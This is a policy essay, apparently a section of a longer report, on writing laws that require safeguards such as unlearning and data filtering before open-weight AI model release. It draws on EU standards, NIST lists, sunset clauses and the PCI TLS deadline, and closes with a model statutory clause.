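The EU's harmonised standards are a compromise. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, then publishes a reference to a particular edition in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow that edition are presumed to comply with the law, but they may comply in other ways. A new edition gives companies this presumption only after the Commission publishes a reference to it, often with a date on which the old edition stops doing so.

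If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission can withdraw or restrict the reference to it. The Commission could therefore exclude a chapter on a broken unlearning method without amending the AI Act or waiting for the standards body to rewrite the chapter. But it has to consult a committee of member states first, so this is unlikely to be quick enough for an attack published last week.

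### A list kept by an agency

NIST keeps the status of each algorithm in documents separate from the binding rule, so it can retire an algorithm without asking Congress to change a law.

A separate list also makes it easier to put a replacement in place before the old technique is retired. In 2022 NIST decided to withdraw SP 800-107, a guide to using hash functions. According to its record of the decision, NIST withdrew the guide only after staff had moved its requirements into the instructions for laboratories that test cryptographic products. Vendors therefore still had to meet those requirements after the withdrawal.

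An agency that can easily remove a bad technique from a mandated list can also easily add one, as NIST did with Dual_EC_DRBG. The statute should therefore state the purpose of the list, require the agency to publish the evidence for each decision, and let outside researchers demand a review. Developers and members of the public should also be able to ask a court whether the agency followed these requirements.

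### "State of the art" wording

A legislator can require the "state of the art" instead of listing techniques, as the EU's code of practice often does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires organisations to take the state of the art into account when they secure personal data. Such wording doesn't need to be amended when a technique fails, but a company may not know what it requires until a regulator or a court disagrees with the company's interpretation.

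German law makes the phrase somewhat clearer by distinguishing it from two similar ones. The Federal Constitutional Court explained the differences in a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar.

- "Generally accepted rules of technology" are the methods that most practitioners already accept.
- The "state of the art" is the front of technical development, so officials may have to settle disputes between experts about what works.
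- The "state of science and technology" covers whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary. If nobody can build them yet, officials must refuse the licence.

The court upheld the third formula for nuclear plants, reasoning that open wording protects people better than details a legislature fixes in advance. If even the best available unlearning method doesn't work, this formula would require the developer of an open-weight model to keep the weights private until one does.

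In Germany an official examined each reactor before the operator could build it, but most AI developers decide for themselves whether they comply, and a regulator may look only after the release. A vague phrase therefore gives the developer most of the power. It is more useful as a backstop, for example to stop a developer from relying on a listed technique that its own staff have already broken.

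### How sunset and review clauses work

A sunset clause ends a requirement on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause obliges a named body to re-examine the requirement, but the requirement stays in force if the review never happens.

A sunset can apply to one law or to many. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) calls the first a specific sunset provision and the second a general sunset law, which makes the legislature regularly review and renew agencies or programmes. Texas has one of the best-known general sunset laws, under which a commission reviews state agencies before their expiry dates.

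In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to add conditional sunsets to many energy regulations. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that existing regulations would expire after one year, and new ones within five years, unless the agency extended them. An agency may extend a regulation any number of times, by up to five years each time, after inviting comments on its costs and benefits. Someone would therefore have to defend a regulation at least every five years to keep it in force.

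### Whether the reviews happen

The UK has tried review clauses on a large scale. A 2015 law requires ministers to provide for reviews of many regulations that affect business, or to explain why a review would be inappropriate. The deadline is usually five years after a regulation takes effect. The Regulatory Policy Committee, the watchdog that checks the government's evidence on regulation, reports in *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025) that departments meet the deadline less than 40% of the time.

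The environment department, Defra, had an especially bad record, having missed every deadline so far. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*, 49 of its 56 required reviews were missed or late, and the other seven were not due yet.

Reviews that do take place can also achieve little. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Is regulation working as intended* (2021) describes reviewers who use only the easiest evidence to find, or know little about how the regulation works in practice, and decision-makers who ignore the results. For an AI safeguard, the easiest evidence to find would be the developer's own tests.

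Public pressure helped for a while. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that the number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 that December, after the committee began naming departments and writing to their senior officials. Defra cut its backlog from ten to one. But in May 2026 the total was still 47, because new reviews fell due while departments slowly worked through the old ones. The energy department promised to finish by autumn 2025, then by April 2026, and missed both deadlines. The science and technology department, which is responsible for AI policy, also missed its April deadline and had four reviews outstanding.

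The European Court of Auditors' *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation* found that EU legislators used review clauses widely but had no common definitions or guidelines for drafting them. A clause that only requires "a review" leaves officials free to decide what to examine, so a clause for AI should specify what reviewers must test.

### Whether sunsets work better

A sunset clause gives officials more reason to act, because they lose the rule if they miss the date. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, examined temporary laws in Israel's parliament, where their share of new legislation had grown from about 3% in the first parliament to 15% in the nineteenth. Most of the laws he studied had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures renew such laws forever. But he did not find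 the expected link between temporary laws and better regulation. A law can expire because nobody cares about it any more, without anyone having studied whether it worked.

Kysar (2011), a legal scholar, similarly argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers the better information or flexibility that supporters promise. Gersen, who studied temporary laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is more favourable. He warns of a "political dark side" but would make temporary legislation the normal choice in certain well-defined areas. An AI safety technique seems a good candidate for temporary approval because people expect the evidence to change soon.

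American states have the longest experience with sunset laws. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes how Colorado passed one of the first broad ones in 1976 and other states followed. The first reviews probably got rid of the least useful agencies. The surviving agencies then learned how to pass them, and the reviews became routine. Several states had repealed or softened their laws by the 1990s.

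The same summary, written by one of the researchers behind the underlying study, associates sunset laws with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. It is hard to believe that sunset laws alone caused this. A state whose output per person would otherwise grow by 2% a year would gain about 22% in a decade, so the laws would have more than doubled its growth. The estimate also shrinks when the researchers exclude states without a good match for comparison. Their advice on design is more convincing. They recommend requiring a positive vote for renewal, with no automatic extensions, because a sunset has little effect if everyone expects renewal.

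*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares all fifty states and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. This is evidence that sunsets have an effect, but an AI regulator wants to drop only the techniques that fail and keep the ones that work. A count of regulations doesn't show which kind was removed.

### A deadline that moved

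Setting a deadline to retire one failed technique is simpler than reviewing a whole body of rules, but the deadline can still be postponed. In April 2015 the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded, told businesses that handle card payments to stop relying on SSL and early versions of its successor, TLS. These protocols protect data as it travels between computers, but SSL and early TLS had flaws that no patch could fix. NIST had already deprecated SSL in 2014. The original deadline for businesses was 30 June 2016.

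In December 2015, about six months before the deadline, the Council moved it to 30 June 2018. Its general manager said the technical change had proved simple, as expected, but "a lot of business issues surfaced" (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015). Some payment companies served thousands of customers worldwide whose systems differed. American shops were also installing readers for chip cards and dealing with browsers' rejection of SHA-1. The Council did not want merchants to turn customers away.

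*Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (Gray, 2015) describes what the Council required in the meantime. New systems had to use TLS 1.1 or later immediately. Payment processors had to offer it by the original date of June 2016, so that any merchant who was ready could switch. Merchants with older systems needed a written plan that listed where they used the weak protocols, how they were reducing the risk, and when they would finish migrating. A payment terminal could stay in use after 2018 if somebody verified that none of the known attacks worked on it and checked again after each new attack.

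The extension was probably too generous, since the Council itself warned that anyone using the old protocols risked a breach. But the conditions stopped the problem from growing and gave merchants steps to take before 2018. An AI regulator could use the same conditions for closed models but should be much stricter with open-weight models, because each new release is like a new payment system that nobody can update.

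In March 2021 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS standard, deprecated the minimum replacement, TLS 1.1, along with TLS 1.0. The Council had recommended TLS 1.2, so merchants who took its advice did not have to switch again. A rule that names a replacement should therefore treat the replacement as provisional too.

### Why not require only a performance test?

Some people would write a rule that sets only a performance test and names no technique. No failed method could then remain compulsory, and a developer could adopt a better one as soon as it appeared. A test would also expose a weak method that a developer had applied badly, whereas an inspector with a checklist might only confirm that the developer had used it.

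This is a good argument against relying on a list alone. But tests become outdated too, and one of NIST's own shows how.

SP 800-22 is a set of statistical tests for random number generators such as Dual_EC_DRBG. The simplest test checks whether a sequence contains about as many ones as zeros. The evaluator counts each one as +1 and each zero as −1, adds them up to get *S*, and calculates

*P* = erfc(|*S*| / √(2*n*)),

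where *n* is the number of bits and erfc is a standard function for the tails of a bell curve. *P* is the probability that a truly random sequence would be at least this unbalanced, and the sequence fails if *P* is below 0.01. A million bits with 501,000 ones give *S* = 2,000 and *P* ≈ 0.046, which is a pass.

The first million binary digits of π pass this test too, although anybody can calculate them. The tests measure whether a sequence looks random, but a key is secure only if attackers can't predict it. Somebody could build a generator whose output passes every test in the set and still predict all of it.

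Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warned in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* that statistical testing "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", meaning expert attempts to break the design. Vendors continued to present a pass as proof of security. In April 2022, NIST decided to revise the document and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators (NIST, 2022). NIST had not yet started the new draft, and in May 2026 its website still offered the 2010 edition with a note that a revision was planned.

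Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness when used to test unlearning. A defence such as SpecDef can pass even a relearning test, although an expert could undo it.

Companies can also design products around a fixed test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could produce a similar result without meaning to deceive anyone, by adjusting a safeguard until it passed the published test.

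If a rule requires a performance test instead of a technique, the regulator still has to keep the test up to date. The test therefore needs an owner, a version number and a retirement procedure, just as a technique does.

### Approved methods plus testing

A regulator can both require AI developers to use a technique from an approved list and test the finished model, as NIST does for cryptographic products.

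Each requirement covers a weakness in the other. Outside experts can spend months attacking a technique before the regulator approves it, but repeating that for every release would take too long. The test on the finished model can catch a bad filter or a method that doesn't suit that model.

Suppose that one approved technique in five is unsound, and that the release test misses a quarter of the models that use an unsound technique. If the errors are independent, 1/5 × 1/4, or 5%, of releases would get through with an unsound technique. But if the regulator used the same test to approve the techniques, the unsound ones were approved because they passed it. The release test would then catch few of the models that use them, and the figure could be close to 20%. The regulator should therefore use different attacks for approving techniques and for testing models, and keep some of the attacks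 in the release test secret.

The rule also needs a way to accept new techniques, or developers will have little reason to invent them. The rule could allow a developer to use an unlisted technique if an outside team attacked the model and failed to restore the knowledge. This would cost more than using a listed technique, but the evidence could later help the regulator decide whether to list the new one.

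### Uncertainty, lobbying and gaps

Developers may object that they can't plan around a list that changes every year. A company chooses its data filter before training begins, and the regulator could retire that version while the model is still in training. For a company whose business depends on publishing weights, this could waste an expensive training run.

The regulator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing its review dates, stating in advance what evidence would count against a technique, and telling developers early when a technique is in doubt. But it shouldn't promise that a filter will remain acceptable until training ends, because a developer could then publish a model with a safeguard known to have failed. A developer whose filter is no longer accepted could still offer the model as a closed service while it looked for a better safeguard.

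Each renewal also gives lobbyists a chance to influence the rule. Before the payment council moved the TLS deadline, it had heard from restaurant and retail associations as well as security experts. The associations' practical concerns may have been justified, but nobody lobbies as hard for customers whose card details a criminal might steal two years later. A company with a new unlearning product could also lobby against a sound older method.

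Lobbyists have less room to influence a review that is limited to a narrow question. Officials should decide whether an attack restores the knowledge within a stated budget, and let the legislature decide the broader question of whether AI regulation is good for business. Someone other than the agency should also check the reviews. For the UK, the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, proposes an independent body to carry them out and a senior politician responsible for getting them done on time. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) would give the job in the US to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. He suggests a pilot study first, which is sensible because the evidence on sunsets is mixed.

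The most serious objection to a sunset clause is that a rule may lapse with nothing to replace it. In July 2023 the US programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists expired because Congress had not renewed it. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but one senator's objection blocked quick approval in the Senate. The government lost its power to inspect the plants and to make their owners keep security plans.

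Legislators can avoid this by making the approval of each technique expire while keeping the duty to protect the model permanent. If officials then miss a deadline, developers lose one way of complying but still have to comply. Developers who rely on the technique will also push the agency to finish its review, a useful pressure that the UK's overdue reviews lack.

### A model clause

The clause below applies these ideas to open-weight models. The legislature would enact the clause itself, and the agency would maintain the three annexes.

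| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | No developer may publish the weights of a covered model unless restoring the hazardous knowledge described in Annex A would cost an attacker more than the budget stated there. |
| Listed techniques | The developer must use a technique that Annex B lists as acceptable, in the version stated, and the model must pass the current test in Annex C. Alternatively, an outside team appointed by the Agency must have attacked the model for 60 days without restoring the knowledge within the budget. |
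| Review interval | The Agency must review every listed technique and test each year. A listing or test expires 18 months after its last completed review. |
| Trigger | Within 30 days of a credible break, the Agency must deprecate the technique. Developers may then rely on it only if they show that their model withstands the new attack. The Agency must disallow the technique once an independent team has replicated the break within the budget. |
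| Notice period | A decision to disallow takes effect 30 days after publication. In an emergency, the Agency may suspend a technique immediately for up to 90 days, after which the technique becomes deprecated unless the Agency has reached a decision. |
| Successor | When it proposes to disallow a technique, the Agency must name the acceptable techniques that remain. If none remains, it must invite candidates within 60 days. The lack of a successor is not a reason to delay. |
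| Fallback | If no acceptable technique or no current test remains, developers may publish weights only after the outside attack described above. |

The purpose states a result, so it stays valid whichever techniques fail. The legislature should set a minimum budget in the statute, because an agency under pressure could otherwise lower the figure until every model passed. Annex A must also specify whether the cost of finding training data counts. Retraining a filtered model can take less than $100 of computing power, so with a $10,000 budget, filtering could pass only if suitable data were scarce and the annex counted the cost of getting it.

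The list of techniques uses both kinds of reference. The statute refers to the current annex, so the agency can update it without new legislation. Each entry in the annex specifies an exact version, so the agency can remove one filter without removing filtering altogether.

A yearly review is frequent for ordinary regulation, but evidence on AI safeguards changes quickly. The extra six months before expiry allow for delays like those in NIST's reviews. The clause also makes tests expire, so the agency can't reject a test for its main purpose and then leave it in use for years.

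The trigger requires the agency to act on new evidence between reviews. Annex C should define a credible break and an independent replication, so that neither the agency nor a developer can invent a stricter definition after seeing the result.

The notice period is only 30 days because nobody can recall published weights. A developer could still try to rush out a model during that time, but the technique would already be deprecated, so the model would have to withstand the new attack before release. A similar clause for closed models could allow four months, with a written migration plan like the ones the payment council required.

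The duty to look for a successor is meant to prevent a repeat of NIST's early reviews of DES, when no replacement was ready. Under the last sentence of that part, a company cannot defend a broken technique by arguing that nothing better exists.

The fallback would be expensive, and small developers might not be able to afford a 60-day attack. The government could share the cost for models that researchers particularly need. A developer that can't arrange an attack, or whose model doesn't withstand one, would have to keep the weights private.
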